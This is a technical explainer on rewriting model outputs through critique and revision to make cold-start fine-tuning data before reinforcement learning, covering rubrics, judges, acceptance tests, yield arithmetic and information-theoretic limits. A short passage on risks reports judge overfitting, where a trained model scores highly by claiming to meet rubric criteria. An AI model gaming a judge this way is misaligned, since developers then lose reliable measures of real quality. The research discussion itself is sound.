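# Critique and rewriting of model outputs as a source of cold-start fine-tuning data

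## What rewriting for a cold start means

Rewriting for a cold start produces training data for a language model. A model drafts an answer to a prompt. Another model, or often the same one, criticises the draft against written criteria, and a model then rewrites the draft in response. Developers discard the drafts and train on many of the rewritten answers before they begin reinforcement learning.

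*SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the procedure with an office email. The writer first puts "Send me the data ASAP", finds this rude on reflection, and changes it to "Hi Ashley, could you please send me the data at your earliest ..." Researchers call the first email the draft, the remark about rudeness the critique, and the second email the rewrite.

### Policies, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

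A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Lambert (2026) explains the term with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers shape language models. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are "heater on" and "heater off", and a simple policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70°F.

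A language model fits the same definition. The situation is the prompt plus whatever text the model has produced so far, and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer *y* to the prompt *x*:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

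Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position *t*. Training changes θ, which shifts probability from some answers to others.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this with a fixed set of prompts and answers. It adjusts θ to make each answer more probable, by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the dataset. In Lambert's example, a model trained only to continue web text may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. After SFT on questions paired with answers, it replies that the capital is Paris. SFT raises the probability of every answer in the dataset, whether the answer is good or bad.

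In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own answers instead of being given them. A scoring procedure assigns each answer a number called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximise the average reward over prompts and sampled answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A thermostat trained this way would at first switch its heater on and off at random, receive a point whenever the room came within two degrees of the target, and gradually learn a sensible rule.

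### Why RL can stall

RL can only strengthen answers that the model actually samples. The report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the formula for one widely used algorithm, GRPO, which draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The quantity $A_i$ determines how much the update makes answer *i* more or less likely. If all the answers to a prompt score zero, or all are perfect, each score equals the mean and the prompt contributes nothing. Lambert reports that many developers therefore first restrict the training problems to those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

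In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how small a model's starting chance of producing the rewarded output can be before it is too small for RL. They used a deliberately artificial task in which the model had to produce one particular film quotation and was rewarded only for the exact words. They ran RL on several Qwen models, once from the unmodified model and once after SFT on data in which a fifth of the examples were the quotation. The figures below give the share of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation.

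| Model | Unmodified, before RL | Unmodified, after RL | With SFT, before RL | With SFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The largest model failed most completely, so size did not help without some initial success at the task. The threshold is so sharp because, with sixteen samples per prompt, a 3.52% chance of success per sample produces at least one success in about 44% of the groups, while a 0.48% chance does so in about 7%.

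The task favors SFT because the fine-tuning data contain the exact string that earns the reward. Changing the reward or the training problems can also help. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 3.9% to 10.2% under an all-or-nothing reward and to 92.2% when a judge gave credit for intermediate steps. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) deliberately excludes SFT and tests alternatives. Its small model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten long branches, and it never succeeded by chance. Success stayed at zero under four RL methods, including some with denser rewards or incentives for varied answers. Mixing in easier graphs with five branches solved the problem, but mixing in graphs with only two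 branches, or with very short ones, did not.

SFT is nonetheless the usual remedy. When it is done before RL, to give RL a usable starting model, it is called a cold start. For the office email, developers would first train a raw model on a few thousand decent emails, so that its samples are at least emails and some are good enough to reward. *Cell-o1* (2025), which trains a model on puzzles about single biological cells, reports that without this step the model got the format and the labels wrong, the rewards were zero or negative, and learning stagnated.

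About half the papers covered by the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) skip the cold start for simplicity, while the others report that it makes early training steadier and convergence faster. Those reports come mostly from teams that had already chosen the method. According to the survey, the best length for a cold start is an open question. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, without SFT, but its base model already solved 15.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition.

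### Criteria and scorers

Many tasks, such as writing an email or giving health advice, have no single correct answer to check a response against, so developers write down what a good answer should contain.

A rubric is such a list, written for a particular prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, shows one for a request to propose a museum exhibit: the answer must contain exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and should use language that stirs curiosity. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, turn a rubric into a number. Each criterion *j* has a weight $w_j$, negative for faults, and a model decides whether the answer meets it ($g_j = 1$) or not ($g_j = 0$):

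$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for the email gives 3 points for asking for the data, 2 for courtesy and 1 for naming a date, and deducts 2 for blaming the recipient. "Send me the data ASAP" scores 3/6, or 0.5. The polite version scores 5/6, or about 0.83. Because a rubric gives partial credit, it is less common for every sample to get zero reward than in the film-quotation task. The case for a cold start therefore depends more on the quality of the early samples than on a total absence of signal.

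A constitution is a set of general principles that applies to every prompt. For example, "Be courteous, and do not assert what you do not know" would apply to the email, a recipe and a question about medication. A constitution is much shorter than a collection of rubrics, but it leaves more to interpretation, since the model has to work out what courtesy requires in each case.

The scorer that applies the criteria may be a judge, which is a model that developers prompt to score or compare answers. Shown the email and the question "Is this polite?", it returns yes or no. A reward model does a similar job by a different route. Developers train it, typically on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, until it can attach a single number to any new answer. In the standard form that Lambert describes, the difference between two numbers gives the probability that a person would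 prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1 > y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the polite email scores 2.1 and the blunt one 0.4, the reward model predicts that people would choose the polite one about 85% of the time. A developer can change a judge's standard in a minute by editing its instructions, but changing the standard of a reward model trained on human choices requires new choices and new training.

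### Where the example answers come from

A cold start requires example answers, and for a long time people wrote them. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 began with roughly 10,000 examples, mostly from people, while Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other models. Human labour is hard to afford at that scale. Lambert puts the price of one human judgement between two answers at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a model's judgement at less than a cent. Writing a full answer takes longer than choosing between two, so the price gap is probably wider for example answers.

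Human-written examples are even harder to collect when the task requires expertise. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and read through many steps before they answer, describes collecting expert examples by hand as labour-intensive, costly and difficult to scale. If the criteria change, some of the examples already collected also become useless. Lambert concludes that for SFT data "synthetic has largely won", although his textbook makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

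Developers now have four usual sources:

- Human writing brings in knowledge and judgement from outside any model, at the highest price per answer.
- Sampling from a stronger model is cheap and needs no human writer, but it presupposes a stronger model and passes on that model's habits along with its skill.
- Rejection sampling draws several answers, often from the model in training, and keeps only those that pass a check, so it selects text without altering it.
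- Critique plus rewriting alters the text, and can therefore produce an answer that was not among the drafts.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) used rejection sampling to create its cold-start data. Its base model mixed languages and drifted off topic when RL began without a cold start. To avoid borrowing ability from a stronger model, the researchers sampled the base model's own answers and kept those that reached the correct result, stayed in English and ended properly. Two thousand of these answers were enough for the cold start.

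That recipe works only if some of the samples are good. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt as the normal range. At Qwen3-1.7B's 0.48% success rate on the film-quotation task, thirty samples would contain a success only about 13% of the time. Rejection sampling therefore yields too few good answers in much the same cases as RL does. Rewriting looks attractive in these cases because a model that seldom produces a good answer in one attempt may still be able to find and fix the faults in a poor one. The central dispute about the method is whether it can, since the same model that made the mistake often has to find it.

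In practice the sources overlap. A stronger model can criticise and rewrite a weaker model's drafts, which combines rewriting with borrowing from a stronger model. A developer can also add rejection sampling by putting every rewrite through an acceptance test, which decides whether it enters the training data.

### One procedure, two uses

Training on rewritten answers goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Its first stage fine-tuned a model on answers that a model had revised according to written principles. The paper does not use the term "cold start", but this stage had the same purpose. It was meant to shift the model's answers in the desired direction so that the later RL stage would need less exploration.

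Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) uses the loop without any training. As in Constitutional AI, a model writes a draft $y_0$, critiques it, and writes a new version $y_1$, and it can repeat the cycle until it reaches a final version $y_n$. Self-Refine returns $y_n$ to the person who asked the question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next question requires the whole loop again. Constitutional AI instead adds the prompt and $y_n$ to a dataset, without the draft or the critique, and SFT then teaches the model to give answers like $y_n$ directly.

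A test in which readers prefer the rewrite to the draft directly supports critiquing and rewriting at answer time. For training, it shows only that the data improved. The model still has to learn from the rewrites to produce answers that good without a critique.

### Three risks

Drift means that the training data, and then the model, move away from the model's original way of answering or from the intended content, as when every short email comes back long and apologetic. Judge overfitting means that judge scores rise without a matching rise in real quality. Wang and colleagues trained one model with SFT on rubric-guided answers from a stronger model, then with RL. It scored 0.830, but only 0.404 when the judge had instructions to give no credit for mere claims of meeting the rubric. Loss of diversity means that the model's answers to a prompt become more alike, which leaves later RL with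 fewer alternatives to compare.

The next sections cover the mechanics of a pipeline and the theory, then the evidence, grouped by kind: tests of the loop without training, controlled training runs, measurements of the text itself, and developers' accounts of what happened when RL began.

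## How a rewriting pipeline works, step by step

A rewriting pipeline has four roles to fill: writer, critic, rewriter and checker. One model can take all four.

### The loop in notation

Call the prompt $x$ and the rubric $\mathcal{R}$. One pass through the loop has five steps.

1. The writer samples a draft from the prompt alone: $y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{write}}(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. The critic compares the draft with the rubric and produces a critique: $c \sim \pi_{\text{critic}}(\cdot \mid x, y_0, \mathcal{R})$.
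3. The rewriter produces a new answer from the prompt, the draft and the critique: $y_1 \sim \pi_{\text{rewrite}}(\cdot \mid x, y_0, c)$.
4. The checker applies the acceptance test $A(x, y_1, \mathcal{R})$, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
5. After a pass, the pipeline stores the pair $(x, y_1)$. After a failure, $y_1$ takes the place of the draft and steps 2 to 4 run again. If the answer still fails after a fixed number of rounds, the pipeline drops the prompt.

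A developer can also run the test on $y_0$, so that good drafts skip the rewriting. Once the dataset $D$ is complete, SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_1)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y_1|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_{1,t} \mid x,\, y_{1,<t}\right)$$

where $y_{1,t}$ is token *t* of the rewrite. When an answer took several rounds, its last version takes the place of $y_1$. The draft and the critique appear nowhere in the formula.

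The training program reads the prompt and answer as one sequence but computes the loss only on the answer, so the model isn't trained to predict the prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), which uses SFT to prepare a model for RL, does this by giving every token outside the answer the label −100, which excludes it from the loss. It also drops any example that fills more than 90% of the maximum sequence length. In a rewriting pipeline, a filter like that would remove the longest rewrites.

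Some developers keep the critique in the training data. *CriticGen* (2026) trains a model on the whole sequence of score, reason, suggested revision and rewrite. This teaches the model to evaluate and repair answers, whereas a cold start for an ordinary assistant only needs to teach it to give good ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks: "My basil plant keeps wilting. What should I do?" The writer produces this draft:

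> Your basil is thirsty. Water it generously every morning, in a pot with drainage holes, and keep it in a bright spot.

The critic compares it with a rubric of four equally weighted items and finds that it fails two. The critique reads: "The answer prescribes water every morning without telling the reader to feel the soil first. It names thirst as the only cause, although waterlogged roots also make basil wilt." The rewriter then produces:

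> You can check the soil by pushing a finger about 2 cm into it. If it is dry, the plant needs a thorough watering. If it is still wet, too much water is probably damaging the roots, and the soil needs to dry out before you water again. The plant also needs a pot with drainage holes and a bright spot.

The checker goes through the rubric again:

| Criterion | Draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to check the soil before watering | Fail | Pass |
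| Names both too little and too much water as possible causes | Fail | Pass |
| Mentions drainage holes | Pass | Pass |
| Has at most 60 words | Pass (22) | Pass (57) |

The score rises from 2/4 to 4/4. The pipeline then stores a record with only two fields, the user's exact question and the 57-word rewrite, so a reader of the dataset can't tell that there was an earlier, worse answer.

The checker has to go through all four items, including the two the draft already passed. A 75-word rewrite could fix both faults and still fail, because the added explanation would put it over the length limit.

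### Templates from a published pipeline

Developers obtain critiques and rewrites by filling in fixed templates. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) compares two constitutions by training a model on each, and prints the templates used. The researchers took 2,000 prompts from a collection meant to provoke unsafe answers. For each prompt, Mistral-Instruct, an open chat model, wrote an answer, criticised it against one randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it.

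| Template | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | "Identify issues with the answer relative to this principle." | Limits the critique to the principle drawn |
| Critique | "Return JSON with keys: rationale, required_changes" | Separates the reason from the list of edits |
| Revision | "Improve the assistant's answer using ONLY the specific critique below." | Discourages edits that the critique did not call for |
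| Revision | "Do not reference the initial answer directly." | Keeps the rewrite intelligible after the draft is gone |

JSON is a plain-text format for labelled data. If the basil draft went through these templates with "Tell people to check before they act" as the principle, the critique might be:

```json
{
  "rationale": "The answer recommends daily watering without any check of the soil.",
  "required_changes": ["Tell the reader to feel the soil before watering."]
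}
```

The rewrite must not mention the initial answer, because the pipeline deletes that answer. A rewrite that opened with "You're right, I should have mentioned the soil" would teach the trained model to apologise for a mistake that isn't in the conversation.

The templates also determine what information each step receives. The critique template includes the principle and the answer but not the user's request, so the critique step cannot reliably detect off-topic answers. The revision template includes the request, the answer and the critique, but not the principle. The principle therefore affects the revision only through the critique, and a mistaken critique goes uncorrected.

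### Who criticises and rewrites

The model that is about to be trained could do the rewriting itself, and its rewrites are likely to be close to on-policy data, meaning answers that it produced or would readily produce. But a raw pretrained model is poor at following an instruction such as "criticise this answer". Bai et al. and Bell et al. therefore used a version that could already follow instructions to write the data, then trained a raw pretrained model on it with SFT. Even the instruction-following model that Bai et al. used sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, so they had to add examples of both to the prompt.

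A model that checks itself can also miss its own mistakes. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use feedback in words, reports that self-correction works less well when the critic tends to miss the same errors the writer makes, especially in smaller models. If a mistake comes from missing knowledge, self-criticism won't supply that knowledge. For example, a model that treats wilting as a sure sign that a plant needs water will write the basil draft and then approve it.

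A rubric can help with self-critique because it may contain a fact the model is missing. Given the item about too much water, the critic only has to compare the response with that item to find the fault. A constitution that only requires accurate advice doesn't supply that fact. Self-critique is therefore safer with detailed rubrics than with general principles, provided the rubrics are right.

A different model of similar strength may have different blind spots. Tayal and colleagues cite work in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning. They also describe critics that use outside evidence, such as search results or program output. That evidence is reliable but available only for some tasks, and the model can still misread the cause of a reported error.

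A stronger model can do the writing, the criticism or both. In the extreme case, it writes the finished answer and no revision is needed. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained an open model to research questions through many searches, used GPT-5 to write complete records of searching and answering for its cold start. More answers pass when the writer is stronger, but the trained model also picks up the writer's habits.

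### One criterion at a time, or all at once

Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles at random for each revision. They expected this to make the rewrites more varied, but did not measure whether it did. A random draw can also miss the fault. If the critic were given only one randomly chosen item of the basil rubric, half the time it would be an item that the draft already meets. The rest of the time, the revision would fix only one of the two faults.

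Giving the critic the whole rubric avoids this, and it lets the rewriter see requirements that conflict, such as a fuller explanation and a 60-word limit. But a long rubric makes the task harder. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, showed their rewriter every criterion and attribute most of the answers that never passed to prompts whose criteria interact or conflict.

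### A written critique or a direct rewrite

Some pipelines skip the critique. The template in *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026) gives the rewriter the draft, a list of the criteria it meets, and a list of those it does not. The central instruction is "Make the minimum necessary edits to satisfy all Unmet rubrics". This saves a model call in each round, but the lists do not include the reasons the draft failed.

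The same template includes the instruction "Avoid adding new facts". This helps prevent invented details, but the basil draft needs a new fact to meet the second criterion. A later rule in the template is narrower, "do not add unsupported facts", and allows the missing fact if it is supported.

Small edits can also leave detectable traces. Li, Ma and colleagues had a model find and rewrite one passage in a good answer so that it broke a criterion. Untrained base models could then pick out the intact version about 80% of the time. The researchers attribute this to abrupt changes of tone and broken references at the edges of the edit. The planted fault may also have been easy to spot, and their test does not separate the two explanations. Still, the result is a reason to have the rewriter rewrite the whole answer when the data are meant to teach good prose.

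Whether the written critique improves the rewrite is a separate question, and tests of the loop on its own can answer it.

### Rounds and stopping rules

The simplest rule is to run a fixed number of critique and revision rounds. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts and trained on the revisions from every round, about 731,000 in total. Using every round gives several answers per prompt, but it also keeps early revisions that later ones correct.

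Another rule is to keep revising until the answer meets every criterion, with a cap on the number of rounds for prompts on which it never does. Difficult prompts then get the most revision, but a checker must be able to mark each criterion as met or unmet. Without such criteria, a judge can compare each new version with the previous one. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) does this and stops when the judge no longer prefers the new version.

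The two stopping rules can disagree. Suppose the first rewrite of the basil answer adds the soil check but still names lack of water as the only cause, and the second only adds a cheerful opening. The loop continues if the judge rates the opening as an improvement, and otherwise it ends with that fault uncorrected. A per-criterion check continues the loop in either case.

### The acceptance test

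The acceptance test determines which faults can reach the training data. Take the incomplete first rewrite from the last example, which repairs one fault of two:

| Test | What the test establishes | Incomplete basil rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Stored |
| Pairwise judge | The judge prefers the new answer to the old one | Probably stored |
| Per-criterion check | The checker finds every item met | Rejected, if the checker is right |
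| Checkable answer | The final result matches a known one | Not applicable |
| Human review | A person approves the answer | Depends on the reviewer |

Bai and colleagues did not test their rewrites, and Bell and colleagues do not describe a test. Without one, every prompt yields an answer, but every failed rewrite also enters the data. Skipping the test saves work and may be acceptable when most rewrites are improvements. A pairwise judge can remove rewrites that are worse than the draft, but it may keep a poor answer because the draft was even worse.

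Checking each criterion separately usually takes one model call per criterion. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of about 110,000 prompts with rubrics, uses a grader template that takes a conversation and a single criterion and returns an explanation with a true-or-false verdict. If a criterion has several parts, the answer has to meet all of them to pass. Ordinary code handles criteria such as word counts, where a model might miscount.

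The grader also has to be reliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured how well model graders agreed with people on 940 criteria, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.58 and one with 30 billion scored 0.74, while much larger models did little better. A small grader saves money but is less reliable at the step where errors do the most damage, and even a large one sometimes passes an answer that should fail.

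Checking an answer against a known result, such as that of a calculation, doesn't rely on the grader's judgement, but it leaves the explanation around the answer untested. Format checks are similar. *DR Tulu* kept only records that followed the expected formats for tool calls and answers, and applied a further filter to questions with short answers. Human review can cover everything, and DeepSeek used it for some of its cold-start data, but it brings back the cost the pipeline was meant to avoid. A cheaper compromise is to have people inspect a random sample of what passed the automatic test.

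### Rejection sampling and context distillation

Two other methods produce the same kind of record, a prompt with a good answer, and need no rewriting.

Li, Zhao and colleagues give a version of rejection sampling that uses a rubric. For a prompt $x$ with candidate answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, they compute

$$S_k = \frac{F(x, \mathcal{R}, a_k)}{S_{\max}}, \qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a_k}\,\{\,S_k \mid S_k > \tau\,\}$$

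As in the email example, the score $S_k$ is the weight of the criteria met ($F$) divided by the highest possible total ($S_{\max}$). The pipeline adds $a^{+}$, the highest-scoring candidate above the threshold $\tau$, to the dataset. If no candidate scores above $\tau$, the pipeline discards the prompt.

They set $\tau$ at 0.6, drew six candidates per prompt from GPT-5.1 and collected 30,000 examples for SFT. An incomplete answer can pass that threshold. If the best of six basil drafts meets three of the four items, for example, it scores 0.75 and enters the dataset with a known fault. A rewriting loop would have told the model to fix the failed item.

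Generating more candidate answers per prompt helps. When Li, Zhao and colleagues increased the number from one to twelve, the average score of the selected answer rose from 63.45 to 79.51 out of 100.

Context distillation changes the prompt instead of the answer. A developer adds helpful text $C$ to the prompt, such as the rubric or a set of instructions, samples an answer, and then trains the model to give that answer without $C$:

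$$y \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid C, x), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

For the basil question, the teacher would get the four criteria before writing its answer. The record would again contain only the question and the answer. This takes one call per example, plus any check, and it works when the model can satisfy the criteria once they are in its prompt. Rewriting helps more when the model needs to be shown a concrete mistake first.

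According to *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation in 2021 to make a model behave as if a long prompt were always present. Later work extended it to instructions, examples and a scratch-pad for intermediate reasoning. The teacher and student are typically the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is the extra text.

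Newer versions give the student more information than a single answer sampled from the teacher. *SIEVE* (2026) trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the likeliest next tokens, so the student also learns from likely tokens that the teacher didn't sample. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), training on the student's own samples consistently gave higher test accuracy than training on text the teacher generated with access to the context.

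Rewriting is closely related to standard context distillation. In both, a model writes an answer with extra text in its context, and the student learns to produce the answer without that text. In a rewriting pipeline, the extra text is the draft and the critique. *On-Policy Context Distillation* found an advantage in using samples written by the student, so rewrites may have the same disadvantage as standard context distillation, though the paper's experiments did not include rewrites.

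### How many prompts yield an example

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when rewriting is worth the trouble. Suppose a share $p$ of drafts passes the acceptance test, and each rewriting round repairs a share $q$ of the answers that still fail. The share of prompts that yield a usable example is then

$$\text{ten samples: } 1-(1-p)^{10} \qquad\quad \text{draft plus three rounds: } 1-(1-p)(1-q)^3$$

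With $q$ at one half, the invented figures come out as follows:

| Drafts that pass | Prompts with a pass in ten samples | Prompts with a pass after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 88% |
| 5% | 40% | 88% |
| 30% | 97% | 91% |

Rewriting works much better than sampling when good drafts are rare, but sampling works better when they are fairly common. At a 5% pass rate, sampling would need 42 drafts per prompt to match the rewriting loop's 88% success rate.

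The rewriting loop also takes fewer model calls at that rate. Assume that each draft, critique, rewrite and check against the whole rubric takes one call, and that both methods stop as soon as an answer passes. Sampling up to ten answers then takes at most 20 calls and 16 on average. The loop takes at most 11 calls, two for the draft and its check and three for each round, and about 7 on average. Sampling takes 40 calls per stored example, and rewriting takes 8.

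Those counts make the loop look somewhat more efficient than it is, because its critique and rewrite calls process longer prompts and its rounds must run one after another, while ten samples can run at the same time. If the checker makes a separate call for each criterion, checking uses most of the compute in both methods. Writing and medical prompts in *RubricHub* average more than 30 criteria each.

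Both formulas also assume independence. The sampling formula assumes that every prompt has the same 5% chance of passing and that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. But real prompts differ in difficulty. If the model passes half the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others, the average is still 5%, but ten samples per prompt yield an example for only 10% of prompts. The rewriting formula assumes that an answer still faulty after two rounds of repair is as easy to fix as a new one. If half of the faulty drafts can be fixed in one round and the rest can never be fixed, three rounds yield 53%, the same as one round.

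The result depends most on $q$, the share of remaining failures that the loop repairs in each round. If 5% of drafts pass, $q$ has to be about 14% for the loop to match drawing ten samples. Below that, a developer would do better to sample more drafts. A model that cannot find its own mistakes could well fall below 14%.

### Yields in a documented pipeline

Researchers rarely report how many prompts their pipelines lose. Li, Ma and colleagues do, although they built their data for a different purpose, to predict how well an untrained base model would do after further training. This required pairs of answers, one that met every criterion and one that broke a chosen few. They bar others from using the pairs as training data, but they produced the good answer in each pair with the loop described here.

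Gemini-3-Pro was given the full rubric and wrote an answer, which GPT-4.1 checked against each criterion. If the answer failed any criterion, GPT-4.1 explained why, and Gemini-3-Pro received the explanation together with its answer and tried again. The prompts covered medicine, law and finance, complex instructions and creative writing. The medical prompts had about 12 criteria each.

| | Answers that meet every criterion | Answers with planted faults |
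|---|---|---|
| Maximum rounds | 5 | 5 |
| Average rounds | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Failed and discarded | under 3% | about 8% |

The final set contains 28,683 pairs. Adding a fault on purpose was harder than removing one. The writer sometimes made the fault too subtle for the checker to find, but more often it accidentally broke a second criterion. In ordinary rewriting, fixing a response on one criterion can likewise break another.

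If the pass rate were constant, a loss of under 3% after five rounds would imply a pass rate of about one half per round, close to the invented figure above. A weak model might not be able to repair its own drafts at that rate, because both models here were far stronger than a typical model before its cold start, and the writer had the rubric from the start.

The figures also depend on GPT-4.1's verdicts, because it both advised the writer and decided when to stop. To check the labels, the researchers reviewed 100 pairs themselves and agreed with the pipeline on 92%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower. Taken at face value, the 92% figure implies that about 2,300 of the 28,683 pairs contain an error in one of the two answers, even though all of them passed the automatic test.

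## What theory says a rewrite can and cannot add

When a model rewrites its own answer, the same parameters produce both the draft and the revision. Any improvement must come either from outside the model or from something the model already contained but did not use in the draft.

### Where new information can enter

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Its usual unit is the bit, the amount that settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Let *X* be the facts about what makes an answer good, and $Z_t$ the model after *t* rounds of training on its own output. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, describe a closed loop as the chain $X \to Z_t \to D_t \to Z_{t+1}$. The current model writes a dataset $D_t$, and the next model learns from that dataset and nothing else. For any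 such chain a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, gives

$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

When a model rewrites its own output without outside input, the rewrite can't contain more information about the subject than the model and its prompt already did. Random sampling doesn't change this, because random numbers carry no information about the subject.

An outside signal *S* breaks the chain. The next model then depends on both $Z_t$ and *S*, and the bound becomes

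$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S \mid Z_t)$$

The last term is what *S* reveals about *X* beyond what the model already holds. This is only a ceiling, and training may extract much less. A rewriting pipeline has four places where such a signal can enter:

| Source | What it could add to the basil answer | When it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The fact that too much water also causes wilting | The model wrote the rubric itself, from the same beliefs |
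| Acceptance test | A verdict that the answer is wrong | The same model gives the verdict without any outside reference |
| Stronger rewriter | Knowledge of root rot | The stronger model has the same gap |
| Outside facts | A page from a gardening manual | The model already knew what the page says |

These sources differ in how much information they can add. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, and only about 0.29 bits if 5% of drafts pass, because the verdict is then nearly always the same. A critique that names waterlogged roots can carry far more. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore places written feedback between a bare score and a full example answer. This applies only to feedback from outside the model. A critique that the same model writes without a rubric adds no outside information, however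 detailed it is.

Li, Sun and Deng classify Constitutional AI as an open loop because its principles are fixed and come from outside the model. But general principles contain few facts, so a loop whose only outside input is a constitution brings in guidance on conduct but almost no factual information.

The signal also has to remain stable. In one of their projects, Li, Sun and Deng trained a judge to infer the rubric from the conversation, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell with every round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the answers stayed the same. The individual critiques looked plausible throughout.

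### What a model can draw out of itself

A rewrite can improve accuracy even if it adds no information. As *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out, computation can make information more accessible without adding any. For example, two large numbers determine their product, but calculating it is still useful.

The simplest way to use this is to filter. If a developer keeps each answer with a weight $w(y)$, the training data follow a distribution proportional to $\pi(y \mid x)\,w(y)$. Answers that the model never gives still have zero probability, and raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the others.

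Rewriting gives the model somewhat more freedom than answering directly, because it also sees a draft and a critique. Suppose advice to check the soil appears in 5% of its drafts and 50% of its rewrites. SFT on the rewrites can raise the 5% towards 50%, but it can't systematically teach advice that appears in neither. Without an outside signal, self-rewriting therefore concentrates probability on what the model already favours when drafting or rewriting.

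Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this concentration sharpening. They start from a self-reward, a score for each answer that comes from the model alone, and define sharpening as any process that shifts the model towards answers with a high self-reward. Their theorems use the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi(y \mid x), \qquad y^*(x) = \arg\max_y \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

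A new model $\hat\pi$ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives the old model's most likely answer $y^*(x)$ with probability at least 1 − δ, on all but a share ε of prompts:

$$P_x\left[\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\right] \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

A model may need training to give its own most likely answer, because it writes token by token and the most likely first token need not begin the most likely answer. Say the basil answer begins with "Water" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, so that each of these answers has a probability of 20%. The other 40% of the time it begins with "Check" and always continues the same way. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, produces one of the 20% answers and misses the 40% one. Ten random samples will almost certainly include the "Check" answer, and comparing whole-answer probabilities identifies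 it. Once training raises that answer's probability above 50%, greedy decoding finds it too.

The cost depends on how often the best answer turns up. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

$C_{\text{cov}}$ is 2.5 in the basil example and would be 1,000 if the answer appeared once in a thousand samples. They prove that SFT on the most likely of *N* samples yields a sharpened model if *N* grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers to the prompt and reads their probabilities can avoid the dependence on $C_{\text{cov}}$. This lower bound doesn't cover a rewriting loop, which also queries the model with a draft and a critique in the prompt. Rewriting may find good answers more efficiently than sampling, but the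 theorem doesn't show that it does.

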